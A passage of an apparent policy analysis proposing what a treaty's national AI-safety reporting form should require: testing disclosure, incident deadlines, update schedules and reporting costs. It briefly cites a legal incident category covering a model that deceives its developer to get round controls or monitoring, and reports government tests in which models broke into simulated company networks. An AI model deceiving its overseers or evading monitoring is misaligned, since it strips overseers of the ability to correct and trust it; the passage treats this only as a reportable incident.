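A treaty can require states to report their testing arrangements publicly, because a hacker gains nothing useful from learning that a rule gives an institute 20 days with a model, or which ministry reads the results. Test results are more sensitive, so the treaty can leave states more freedom over what they disclose about them.

The United States has kept even much of the first part secret. When the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework on 3 August, it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The administration later declined to produce key documents about it, despite a September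 agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asks whether the administration's framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If an American rule could end the British institute's access to American models, British ministers and the institute's partners in the international network would want to know. It would take one line for a state to report whether its rules restrict developers from giving foreign testers access, and a treaty could require each state to do so.

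There are good reasons to keep other things confidential:

- Test questions lose their value if developers can train models on them.
- A report on a software flaw helps attackers until somebody fixes the flaw.
- Detailed results on biological weapons may contain the very instructions that the test was meant to keep out of circulation.
- The name or existence of an unreleased model can be a trade secret.

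None of these reasons applies to a short post-release notice that gives the model's name, the tester, the dates, the risks tested, the kind of access and whether the model exceeded the limit in the state's rules. Reporting tests of unreleased models is harder. A notice about GPT-6.1 Astra, for instance, would have revealed an unannounced OpenAI product to competitors. The notice could wait until the developer releases the model or publicly abandons it.

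The AI Security Institute has shown how much a tester can publish without helping attackers. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute disclosed that it had switched off the safeguards, that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. It also gave a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Readers can use these facts about the setup to judge how alarming the result is, and they matter more for that purpose than the technical details of the break-in.

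The Paris signatories promised to publish their non-sensitive findings, but the companies among them qualified their commitment to testing. According to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, developers will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements. A company can therefore decline a test, leaving nothing to publish. It would help if each state reported who decides which findings are sensitive, because unwelcome results are more likely to stay private if the developer decides than if a public body does.

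Secrecy also makes unfair treatment hard to detect. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could hold back one company's model while letting through a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested, though it has no evidence that this has happened. Publishing three dates after each model's release (when testers got access, when the government replied and when the model was released) would show whether some companies wait much longer than others, without revealing what the testers found.

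### Whether to count tests and delays

A state could have an excellent testing law but run no tests. Asking how many models testers examined in the past year would reveal this. According to Signal and Syntax, the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, which suggests that a voluntary scheme can be quite active. But the figure does not show how many models the centre tested before release, because its agreements also cover assessment after release and one model may go through several evaluations.

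A simple count would also reward the wrong kind of work. Compare two institutes:

*40 models × 1 day each = 40 days of testing*

*4 models × 30 days each = 120 days of testing*

The institute that tested 40 models looks ten times as active, although it did a third of the testing. If governments believed that others were ranking them by the number of models tested, they would have a reason to run a quick benchmark on every minor version, leaving their staff less time for the difficult tests.

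A state could instead report the share of covered models released in its market last year that someone other than the developer tested before release, such as six of eight. This would solve part of the problem, because repeated tests of the same model would not raise the share. Shallow tests still could, so the share needs to appear beside the state's answer on testing days and access. A share is also fairer than a count to countries with few developers.

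The number of delayed releases is much harder to interpret. A zero might mean that the models were safe, that the tests were weak, that nobody had the power to delay a release, or that developers withdrew bad models before officials had to step in. GPT-6.1 Astra would not appear in a count of delays by government. GPT-5.6 might appear if the United States counted a request to a company as a delay, which it probably would not. A high number could result from dangerous models, a cautious ministry, or an institute with too few staff to finish its tests on time.

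A target for delays would be worse still. A ministry that wanted to look strict could postpone several harmless releases by a day, which would burden developers without making anyone safer. It would be more useful for states to report whether a public body has ever used its power to delay or restrict a model and, if so, when it last did and on what legal ground. One well-documented case is enough to show other governments that the power works, so a state would gain nothing by delaying or restricting more models just to report them.

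## Giving start dates, deadlines and an update schedule

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but developers don't have to comply with it until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If the United States filed a national statement today and listed the law without a start date, readers would assume that it already bound developers. If the statement left the law out, it would be wrong within a month. A state therefore needs to report when each measure takes effect, what deadlines its rules set for developers, and when it will next revise the statement.

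### When a measure starts to bind

Four words cover most of a rule's life, provided the treaty defines them:

- *Proposed*: a government or legislator has published a draft, but nobody has made a final decision.
- *Adopted*: the decision is final, but the duties have not started.
- *In force*: a developer that ignores the measure is breaking it.
- *Enforced*: a public body can penalise a developer that breaks it.

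Without definitions, officials would use terms such as "in force" and "enforce" in different ways. The EU's AI Act "entered into force" on 1 August 2024, six months before it imposed any duties. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act* reported in January 2026 that South Korea would be the first country to enforce such a law, but also described a "de facto deferral of regulation".

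The AI Act has many dates, so no single one describes it. Most of the dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the deadline for older models comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with no duties yet |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans |
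| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
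| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

Even for frontier models alone, an official could truthfully give 2025, 2026 or 2027 as the year when the rules apply. A company that released a model in September 2025 had to comply at once, though the Commission could not fine it until August 2026. A rival that released a similar model in July 2025 had until 2027 to comply.

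Companies complied to some extent during the year when the rules were in force but not enforced with fines. The European Commission reports that developers gave it information and discussed their risk assessments with it, and that most of the relevant companies signed the Code of Practice.

Governments can also change dates after reporting them. The EU's high-risk rules, which cover uses of AI in areas such as hiring, education and credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 1 July, SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026) reported final approval of their postponement, but the amendment took effect only on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An EU statement filed on 20 July would have had to give 2 August as the legal start date, although officials knew the rules would not start then. The form should therefore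 have room for adopted changes that have not yet taken effect. It should also keep the old date beside the new one, so that readers can see which governments postpone their rules and for how long.

The word "enforced" is hard to apply to South Korea's AI Basic Act. The Act has applied since 22 January 2026, but the science ministry is generally deferring both investigations and fines for at least the first year, according to the US International Trade Administration. Digital Today lists the exceptions as deaths, human rights violations and damage to the nation. The grace period has no fixed end date.

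Three fields per measure would capture all this. On 5 December 2026 they would read:

| Measure | Status | Binds developers from | Penalties possible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | Enforced | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| The same duties for older models | Adopted | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | 22 January 2026 | 22 January 2027 at the earliest, except in grave cases |
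| New York's RAISE Act | Adopted | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| The MONITOR Act, a US Senate bill | Proposed | Does not arise | Does not arise |

State A would enter "2025" as the start date of its two voluntary agreements and "does not arise" for penalties. State B would need to give one more date for its statute, because the law already applies but the first tests are not due until 2027. Without that date, a government that wanted to rely on State B's test results would ask for them a year too early.

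### How fast developers must report an incident

How strict a reporting deadline is depends on when the clock starts and which incidents count, as well as on its length. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and New York will give them 72 hours, but New York's rule is not necessarily five times as strict.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* set the American rules. The EU's AI Act requires reports only "without undue delay". The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets numerical deadlines for companies that sign it.

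| | EU Code of Practice | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| The clock starts when the developer | Learns that its model was involved; reasonable suspicion that it caused the harm is enough | Discovers the incident | Determines that an incident occurred, or knows enough to believe so reasonably |
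| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| Later reports | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final one within 60 days after that | Optional | Optional |

The form needs to let a state enter several deadlines, because a deadline can depend on the type of incident. Under the Code, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The shorter deadlines make sense for disruptions and cybersecurity breaches because officials can still limit the damage while it is spreading.

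New York's politicians disagreed about how long the deadline for reporting an incident should be and when it should start. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the governor proposed California's 15 days, with a duty to report only once an incident had definitely happened. Legislators insisted on 72 hours, starting once there was a reasonable belief that an incident had happened.

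Two invented incidents show how much the details matter. In the first, a developer loses control of its model at a hospital and a patient is injured. In the second, thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt. In both, the developer has good reason to believe on 3 March that the incident happened and involved its model, and an investigation confirms this on 12 March.

| First report due | Patient injured | Weights stolen, nobody hurt |
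|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 18 March | 8 March |
| New York | 6 March | No report |
| California | 27 March | No report |

The EU and California both allow 15 days to report the injury, but California's report could arrive nine days after the EU's if Route Fifty is right that California's 15 days start only when the incident is confirmed. The statute uses only the word "discovering", so a cautious developer might count from 3 March.

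The theft shows a larger difference. California and New York have the same four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk (over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage);
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

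Under the EU Code, stealing a copy of a model's weights is a reportable breach even if nobody has been hurt and no major damage has been done. Other governments would probably want to know about a theft quickly, since the thieves could run the model anywhere.

Even a careful official could copy the wrong definition into the form, because California's SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The second definition, in its whistleblower rules, also counts a theft of weights that results only in damage to property. The EU AI Act poses a similar risk, because *Article 73* separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report "serious incidents". Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance covers that duty but not the one for the most capable models.

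A treaty could ask states how their law applies to specific cases instead of asking for its definitions. It could ask, for example, "If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, would the developer have to report it?" and ask the same about an AI agent that breaks into another company's network. Both questions have short answers. Officials may hesitate to interpret their own law on a public form, and courts may later disagree with them, so the form should allow "unclear" as an answer. Readers would still learn more from three or four cases than from several pages of statutory definitions.

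The form should also establish who can see a report. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and plan to publish anonymised totals once a year, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. California may share individual reports with its legislature and governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but its list of recipients does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may pass them to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones. If neither state passes a report on, another party to the treaty could wait a year to learn of an incident, and still not learn which company was involved.

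Other deadlines need the same details as those for incident reports: the time allowed, the event that starts the count and the recipient. For example, large developers in both states have 30 days to publish a changed safety framework and their reasons for the change. Unlike incident reports, these updates are due to the public, and the count starts when the framework changes.

### How old a statement gets

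If governments revise their statements every T years, the statements on file are on average T/2 years old, because each one ages from zero to T years before the government replaces it.

That average treats all ageing alike, but an old statement can still be accurate if nothing has changed. Suppose that changes to a country's policy come at random, λ times a year on average. The chance that no change has happened t years after filing is e^(−λt). Averaged over the whole interval, the share of the time that the statement is out of date in at least one respect is

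*1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)*

With one change a year, the existing intervals compare as follows:

| Interval | Who uses it | Average age | Share of the time out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Governments, for pledges under the Paris Agreement | 30 months | 80% |
| 3 years | Governments, for reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety | 18 months | 68% |
| 2 years | Large developers, for disclosure statements in New York | 12 months | 57% |
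| 1 year | Large developers, for reviews of their safety frameworks in California and New York | 6 months | 37% |

The treaties' reporting intervals suit documents that go out of date slowly. A climate pledge mostly sets a target for a year well in the future, so it can still be accurate after four years, and the Paris Agreement has separate progress reports every two years. Reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety concern power stations that operate for decades. A national statement on AI describes current rules, so, like New York's disclosure statement, it goes out of date faster than a climate pledge.

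The Council of Europe's convention on AI is closer in subject but less specific. Under Article 24, a party must report within two years of joining and "periodically thereafter", in a format that the parties choose later. "Periodically" sets no maximum interval, so a government that reported once and then waited eight years could fairly argue that it had complied. An AI treaty should state the interval in its text.

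From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The legislature can ignore the advice. A national statement could easily report the date of each such review, so that readers would know whether the definitions had been checked recently.

The AI Security Institute's tests show how much models can change within a year. In April 2026, the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a small, weakly defended company network. It estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed on the institute's second network. The institute then found that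 a newer version of the model completed the attack on the small network in 6 of 10 attempts and the one on the second network in 3 of 10.

The AI Security Institute then built harder networks. The hardest has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never got through it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had done so by 1 December, when the institute published the results. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) adds that the speed of progress had surprised the institute.

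All of this took less than eight months. A yearly statement filed on 31 March 2026 would still be current, although it would predate any model beating even the small network. Under a five-year cycle, it might remain current until 2031. The results show that a specialist body that tests models all year can misjudge the pace, and most ministries know less than such a body. They do not show that models can break into any well-run company, because nobody was defending these networks.

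A state's statement becomes inaccurate only when its policy changes. If a country's threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP in March and still is, its statement is still accurate, even if new models have made the threshold a poor guide to danger. But in some countries policy changes about as fast as the models do. If the US government had filed a statement on 1 June 2026, it would have needed to revise it five times by the end of September: for the voluntary testing order, the start and end of the export controls on Anthropic's models, the testing framework and the accord.

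The export controls lasted 18 days. They began and ended between two yearly filings, so no yearly statement would have shown them. Each statement should therefore list measures that started and ended since the previous statement.

### Fixed dates and triggers

Instead of setting a fixed date, a treaty could require states to revise the statement after certain events. Drafters would probably consider four triggers: a new law, a changed threshold, a serious incident and the arrival of the first developer covered by the rules.

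A treaty can use one general trigger that requires a state to update its report whenever an existing answer becomes wrong. This replaces separate triggers for a new law, a changed threshold and a first covered developer. Compliance is also easy to check, because outsiders can usually look up the date of a law or a public release. The hardest change for a government to notice is the arrival of a first covered developer, if its law does not require registration, and announcing one too early could reveal an unreleased model. The duty to report a first developer should therefore start when that developer releases its first covered model or otherwise makes it public.

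A separate trigger for serious incidents adds little and may do harm. If an incident leads a government to restrict a model or change a rule, the general trigger already applies. But an incident may also leave every answer on the form correct, and supporters of a separate trigger want a government that changed nothing after a dangerous failure to have to confirm that publicly. The trigger would depend on each state's own definition of an incident, which would give governments a reason to keep their definitions narrow. The EU would have to revisit its statement after a theft of weights that California would not hear about, and a state with no reporting duty might never have to revisit its own. State B can still promise voluntarily to revisit its statement after a serious incident.

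Assuming again one change a year, if a trigger makes a government always update its statement within a month of a change, the statement would be accurate for a year on average and then out of date for at most a month, or at most about 8% of the time. With a yearly schedule alone, it would be out of date 37% of the time.

The weakness of a trigger is that silence has two meanings. If a government has filed nothing for three years, its policy may have stayed the same, or the official who kept the form may have left. A fixed date removes the doubt because a missing filing is obvious to everyone, and it limits how long a forgotten change can stay hidden. New York's disclosure statement combines both methods. A large developer must renew it every two years, when ownership of a model changes hands, or when the information in it materially changes, whichever comes first. A treaty could adopt a similar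 rule:

> Each party shall confirm or revise its statement by 31 March every year. It shall also revise any answer within 30 days after a law, decision, agreement or public release makes that answer wrong.

The treaty does not use New York's word "material" here, because governments could argue for months about whether a change was material. As a result, states will have to report some trivial changes, such as a new telephone number. California and New York give companies thirty days to publish a changed framework, and a ministry should be able to correct one line of a form as quickly. Where a state has to list the laws of its provinces or constituent states, its officials may need longer to learn of a change.

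### The burden on small administrations

The best argument against yearly updates is that officials are already tired of filing returns under the Biological Weapons Convention. A small ministry that falls behind on a yearly form may give up on it, and a five-year-old statement is more useful than none. But a long interval does not guarantee compliance. Dozens of parties to the Paris Agreement were more than a year late with their latest pledges, even though they had five years to prepare.

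The reply is that most countries would have nothing to change in most years. Suppose that a full statement takes ten working days and a confirmation takes half a day:

| Schedule over five years | Working days |
|---|---|
| One full statement | 10 |
| One full statement and four "no change" confirmations | 12 |
| Five full statements | 50 |

The yearly schedule takes two more days of work than the five-yearly one if states can confirm that nothing has changed, and 40 more if they cannot. These figures are illustrative, but the real ratio is probably similar, because most of the work is finding out which office holds each fact. The cover page for returns under the Biological Weapons Convention already has a box for such confirmations, marked "Nothing new to declare".

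When a government confirms that nothing has changed instead of filing a full return, readers have to find the last full return to learn what is still in place. A secretariat can solve this by republishing the whole statement with the new confirmation date. Stopping officials from confirming without checking is harder. If the secretariat checks each year that the cited laws are still in force and sends the government a list of apparent changes before the deadline, an official who has only half a day for the task will at least know where to look.

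## Choosing the final list of required, optional and omitted elements

The six candidates break down into about thirty fields, more than most governments would fill in carefully. The table below applies the selection test to each field. Every party must answer a required element, even if the answer is "none". An optional element goes in a separate supplement with fixed wording, and a state may leave it blank. An omitted element appears on neither form.

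Readers learn nothing from a blank, so "optional" makes sense only for facts that are useful even when other states don't report them. For example, if State B names its testing method, that helps a government considering State B's results even if State A does not name one.

| Element | Verdict | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Coverage* | | |
| What decides coverage (compute, revenue, capability and so on) | Required | Every kind of policy fits a category, and answers vary |
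| Threshold value and its legal effect | Required | Developers need it before they start training |
| Which compute counts, including for modified and distilled models | Required | Readers can't compare thresholds without it |
| Exemptions | Required | States with equal thresholds may cover different models |
| Internal deployment | Required | It settles whether rules apply before release |
| Number of developers and released models covered | Required | It is the only common unit for different kinds of rule |
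| Power to cover a model below the threshold | Optional | Few states have a threshold |
| *Agencies* | | |
| Contact point | Required | Other governments need it in an emergency |
| Power to demand information, with the maximum penalty | Required | It separates legal power from goodwill |
| Power to delay, restrict or forbid a model | Required | Governments and developers both act on the answer |
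| Staff and budget | Optional | Figures help a secretariat but vary with what officials count |
| Duty to promote the AI industry | Omitted | Nearly every state would give the same answer |
| *Risk assessment* | | |
| Risks that developers must assess | Required | Answers line up if the form describes events |
| Who sets the unacceptable level and who reviews the assessment | Required | A few lasting categories cover every policy |
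| The unacceptable level itself | Optional | Few rules contain one, and it needs free text |
| Kinds of evidence, and any published method | Optional | It matters mainly to a government that may accept the results |
| *Testing before release* | | |
| Who tests, and on what basis | Required | It separates law, agreement and custom |
| The event that tests must precede, with days and access | Required | "Before release" can mean very different tests |
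| Limits on foreign testers | Required | One state's rule can end another state's testing |
| What becomes public | Optional | Readers can see what a state publishes |
| Share of released models tested | Optional | It misleads without the days and access |
| Number of models tested or delayed | Omitted | It rewards quick tests and needless delays |
| *Timelines* | | |
| Legal status and start dates | Required | Readers need to know what binds developers now |
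| Incident-reporting deadline, starting point and recipient | Required | Developers may have only days to comply |
| Answers about invented incidents | Optional | Officials may refuse to interpret their own law |
| Bills and draft policies | Optional | Governments could fill the space with promises |
| *Updates* | | |
| Measures that ended since the last statement | Required | Short-lived measures would otherwise never appear |
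| Date of the next legal review | Optional | Few readers would act on it |
| Dates of the last and next statements | Omitted | The secretariat already has them |

The contact point is an exception to the test, kept only for emergencies.

Existing rules provide a check on the table's first row. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues rules in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. Three had no definition of general-purpose AI. Fifteen defined it only by a written description or by the kind of content it produces, and two, the European Union and South Korea, also used a compute threshold. A question about what decides coverage would therefore get different answers from the two jurisdictions in 81 of the 190 possible pairs, or 43%. If the question accepted only a FLOP figure,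 the answers would differ in just 37 pairs, or 19%, because eighteen jurisdictions would answer "none".

The mapping also shows why the form has to include legal status. Of 382 provisions, only 22% were in binding law, and most of the provisions that used the word "must" were not. Guidance can still have a strong effect, however. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". Readers would need to know both a document's legal status and what happens to a company that ignores it, but the form can reliably capture only the legal status.

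### Seven other candidates

*Security of model weights.* Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without following any of the other rules on the form. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list protection of weights among the measures that governments must start early. They reason that inspectors can monitor a model's use only if they know where all the copies are, and that strong security could keep the weights inside a monitored data centre.

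On the security of model weights, the treaty should require states to report only whether developers have a legal duty to protect weights against theft and, if so, which published standard applies. Another government could use the answer when it decides whether to let its own companies store a model in the reporting state. The form should not ask for a description of the actual defences, because that would help thieves and outsiders could not check it.

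*Ability to shut a model down.* If a model starts causing harm, officials will want to know whether anyone can shut it down. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from an international group of AI scientists, recommends checks that safely shut a model down when someone uses it outside the conditions it was approved for.

Schwab and colleagues found that only two of the twenty jurisdictions, Australia and India, have rules on testing whether people can stop or override a system. The Australian rules come from New South Wales and apply to its government agencies, not to frontier developers. A yes-or-no question would distinguish 36 of the 190 pairs of jurisdictions. A "yes" would also be hard to interpret, since a developer can switch off its own servers but not copies that other people have downloaded. The useful information is about legal powers to order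 a model switched off. The question about delaying or restricting a model can cover those powers, so a separate element would add little.

*Whistleblower channels.* An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a developer skipped a test. Scher and Thiergart judge that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, have strong precedents and can verify many kinds of claim, including claims about how companies develop models and how factories make chips. Unlike most of the technical methods they review, these need no new hardware.

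Still, this element belongs in the supplement. Many countries have general whistleblower laws, so many would answer "yes" to a simple question, which would reveal little about AI. Scher and Thiergart are also concerned with agreements between governments, where an employee might have to report a violation by the state itself. The important question is whether an employee may lawfully tell a body outside the country, and many governments would probably withhold the answer. A treaty that doesn't limit AI development also gives employees fewer violations to reveal.

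*Enforcement record.* Two states can have the same law and apply it very differently, which is hard for outside researchers to see. Schwab and colleagues found that 48% of the 144 public bodies they mapped held enforcement powers, but could not establish whether those bodies had the staff to use them. Governments know what they have enforced, so a treaty could require them to report information that a study of legal texts cannot provide.

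A count of fines would be as hard to interpret as a count of delayed releases, so the treaty should instead require states to report the date and legal ground of their most recent penalty or restriction. An answer of "never" is more informative for a five-year-old law than for a five-week-old one, and readers can check the law's start date on the same form.

*Public spending on safety.* Spending can be compared between states in a common unit, unlike the rest of AI safety policy. The IDAIS statement calls on states to give their safety institutes enough resources and proposes research funds that would grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. Without national spending figures, nobody could tell whether governments had followed these recommendations.

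The form should omit total spending on AI safety, because the figures would look more comparable than they are. One government might count a university grant on machine ethics, another its military's work on cyber defence, and a third only its testing institute. Agreeing on a definition would take years. The institute's own staff and budget should stay in the supplement.

*National circumstances.* A poor country can look careless if its report answers "none" to every item. Schwab and colleagues point out that much national AI policy concerns access to computing power, skills and local languages, which many governments consider the more pressing part of AI policy. The Paris Agreement's information rules leave room for national circumstances partly for such reasons.

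But free text would let every government explain away its answers, and readers could not compare the explanations. A fair reader mostly needs to know whether the country has a frontier developer, which a factual question can establish. Governments can put anything else in a note of up to 100 words in the supplement.

*Why the policy is fair or adequate.* A government that has to defend its policy in public gives critics specific claims to challenge. Legislators and journalists could quote the defence back to ministers after an accident. Climate negotiators thought such a defence valuable enough to give it its own heading.

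The form should omit governments' assessments of whether their own policies are adequate, which fail the selection test more clearly than any other candidate. Every government will describe its policy as adequate, no outsider can check the claim, and a state without a policy would have to defend not having one. Governments that want to make their case can do so in a speech.

### What states without a frontier developer should file

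Most parties would have no frontier developer. If the treaty made reporting optional for them, readers could not distinguish a state with no rules from one that had rules and did not report them. The Paris Agreement is a precedent for excusing some states. *The Enhanced Transparency Framework in Practice* (Kosma, 2024) explains that small island states and the least developed countries may file the two-yearly progress reports at their discretion, while other developing countries must file but may use some flexibility.

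A state should get the shorter form if it has no rules, whether or not it has a frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues counted a jurisdiction as having no frontier developer if, according to published outside estimates, no company headquartered there had trained a model above 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026. By that measure the European Union has none, yet it has the most detailed law. Kenya and Nigeria also have none, and both are considering bills that would impose demanding duties on foreign developers.

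The mapping is a useful trial of what such states would report. Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They accepted only primary texts, and used AI to help extract the provisions. An outside expert then checked the findings for each jurisdiction. They looked for four kinds of provision:

- duties to assess risks to a whole sector or society;
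- evaluation of models and verification of claims about them;
- prohibitions, and ways of detecting breaches;
- duties to report serious incidents.

A text could pass the scope test in two main ways: it could define general-purpose AI, or a recognised subclass such as generative AI, as its subject, or its provisions could address risks specific to such AI. Loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons always counted as such risks. A law in general language counted only if it targeted a harm such as voice cloning and expressly covered material made with AI. Schwab and colleagues excluded defence, national security and companies' voluntary commitments.

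A total of 101 texts passed. All twenty jurisdictions except South Africa had at least one relevant provision, although Chile and Nigeria had only bills.

Schwab and colleagues recorded an absence as confirmed only after a complete search, and otherwise marked the coverage as uncertain. On incident reporting, 78 of their 105 records are confirmed absences. An ordinary tracker of AI laws would show only the other 27, and readers would have to guess about the 78. The sample was not random and the scope was wider than frontier models, so the proportions might not hold for all the parties to a treaty. But the mapping shows that outsiders can confirm an absence with reasonable confidence, which would help a secretariat check a state's claim that it has nothing to report.

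South Africa also shows what a blank can hide. The government published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026. Journalists then discovered that some of the academic journals it cited did not exist (ITWeb, *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026). The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, saying that the false references had compromised its credibility (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). In August, *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the country was missing from the bank's map of economies with a national AI strategy. Someone who saw only the map could not tell whether South Africa had ignored the subject, was still working on a strategy or had not replied to an inquiry.

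Here is how it might fill in the short form today, on the evidence of the mapping and later news reports:

| Question | South Africa's answer, 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Contact office | Department of Communications and Digital Technologies |
| Developer that has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | None |
| Laws, agreements or guidelines for frontier developers | None |
| Body that can compel a developer to give information | None |
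| Body that can delay, restrict or switch off a model | None |
| All other required questions | Does not arise |
| Bills and draft policies (optional) | National AI policy: redraft due before the cabinet by March 2027, then public comment |

Officials would have to confirm the two answers about powers, because those questions cover any law, while Schwab and colleagues looked for rules aimed at general-purpose AI. Their search could have missed a general power in, for example, consumer or telecommunications law.

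Each nil return is useful to somebody. A developer learns that it has no AI safety papers to file in South Africa before a launch. Another government learns that developers don't have to tell the South African authorities about incidents, so it should contact the department itself if it discovers one. A researcher can put the country in the "no rules" group instead of the "no data" group. Readers can see that South Africa signed the September appeal for mandatory testing without requiring such testing at home.

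The optional line is the most useful one for the secretariat. The date comes from *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026), and it means that an offer of drafting help should arrive this winter. Later statements may be longer, because several regulators might eventually need a line each. *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (van Rooyen, 2026) describes a plan under which the government would issue guidelines and leave individual sectors to write their own AI strategies.

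### What 15 or 60 fields would cost

The time a state spends on reporting is roughly

*fields × hours per field × filings a year*

Suppose that an official needs five hours for each field in the first statement. Fifteen fields would then take 75 hours, or about ten working days. Suppose also that confirming each field takes 15 minutes a year, and that one answer in fifteen changes each year and takes another five hours to correct. A drafter who split every compound question and made the whole supplement compulsory might end up with a 60-field form.

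| | 15 fields | 60 fields |
|---|---|---|
| First statement | 75 hours | 300 hours |
| Confirmation, each later year | 3.75 hours | 15 hours |
| Corrections, each later year | 5 hours | 20 hours |
| Total over five years | 110 hours | 440 hours |
| Average per year | 22 hours | 88 hours |

For 100 parties, the five-year totals are 11,000 and 44,000 hours. The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. They probably underestimate the time needed for the longer form, because the fields that a drafter adds last tend to need free text or new data. A state on the short form would spend much less time, since seven answers at two hours each take 14 hours and a confirmation takes less than two.

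Official estimates for other forms give a rough check. The US government estimates that 725 companies spend a total of 15,815 hours a year on one set of forms connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention, or about 22 hours each (Federal Register, 2025). Single responses take from ten minutes to twelve hours. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that a company's report takes three to four hours, depending on whether the information is available and on internal coordination. A ministry that has to consult four other ministries will usually take longer.

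Climate reporting costs far more. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for developing countries' reports under the Paris Agreement, offers up to $600,000 for each two-yearly report, up from $484,000 in its previous funding period (GEF). By May 2025 it had provided $109 million for 163 reports in 111 countries, or about $670,000 per report (GEF, 2025). Countries can exceed the basic $600,000 ceiling by drawing on other grants. These figures show what the fund provided, and countries' actual spending may differ.

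Much of that money pays for producing data. An earlier breakdown from GEF (2022) allocated $160,000, about a third of the $484,000, to the inventory of greenhouse gas emissions. A national statement on AI needs no comparable inventory. Even at an assumed $100 an hour, 440 hours would cost $44,000, less than a tenth of the ceiling for one climate report.

Cost is therefore a weak argument against 60 fields. Staff time is a better one, because in a ministry with two AI officials, the first long statement would take about two months of one person's work. Funding also does not guarantee that reports arrive on time. The Commonwealth Secretariat (2026) found that 23 of its 56 member countries filed their first Paris progress report by the deadline. Some of the other 33 were small states that could choose when to report, so not all of them were late, but readers still had no report from more than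 half of the members at the deadline.

Rich parties that want to help others report should fund permanent reporting staff instead of individual reports. UNFCCC's *Survey on the benefits and outcomes of and lessons learned* (2026) collected lessons from 40 respondents involved in Paris Agreement reporting. They said that permanent national reporting units worked better than support for one report at a time, because the units keep their records and experience. They also said that limited or unpredictable funding was a common problem.

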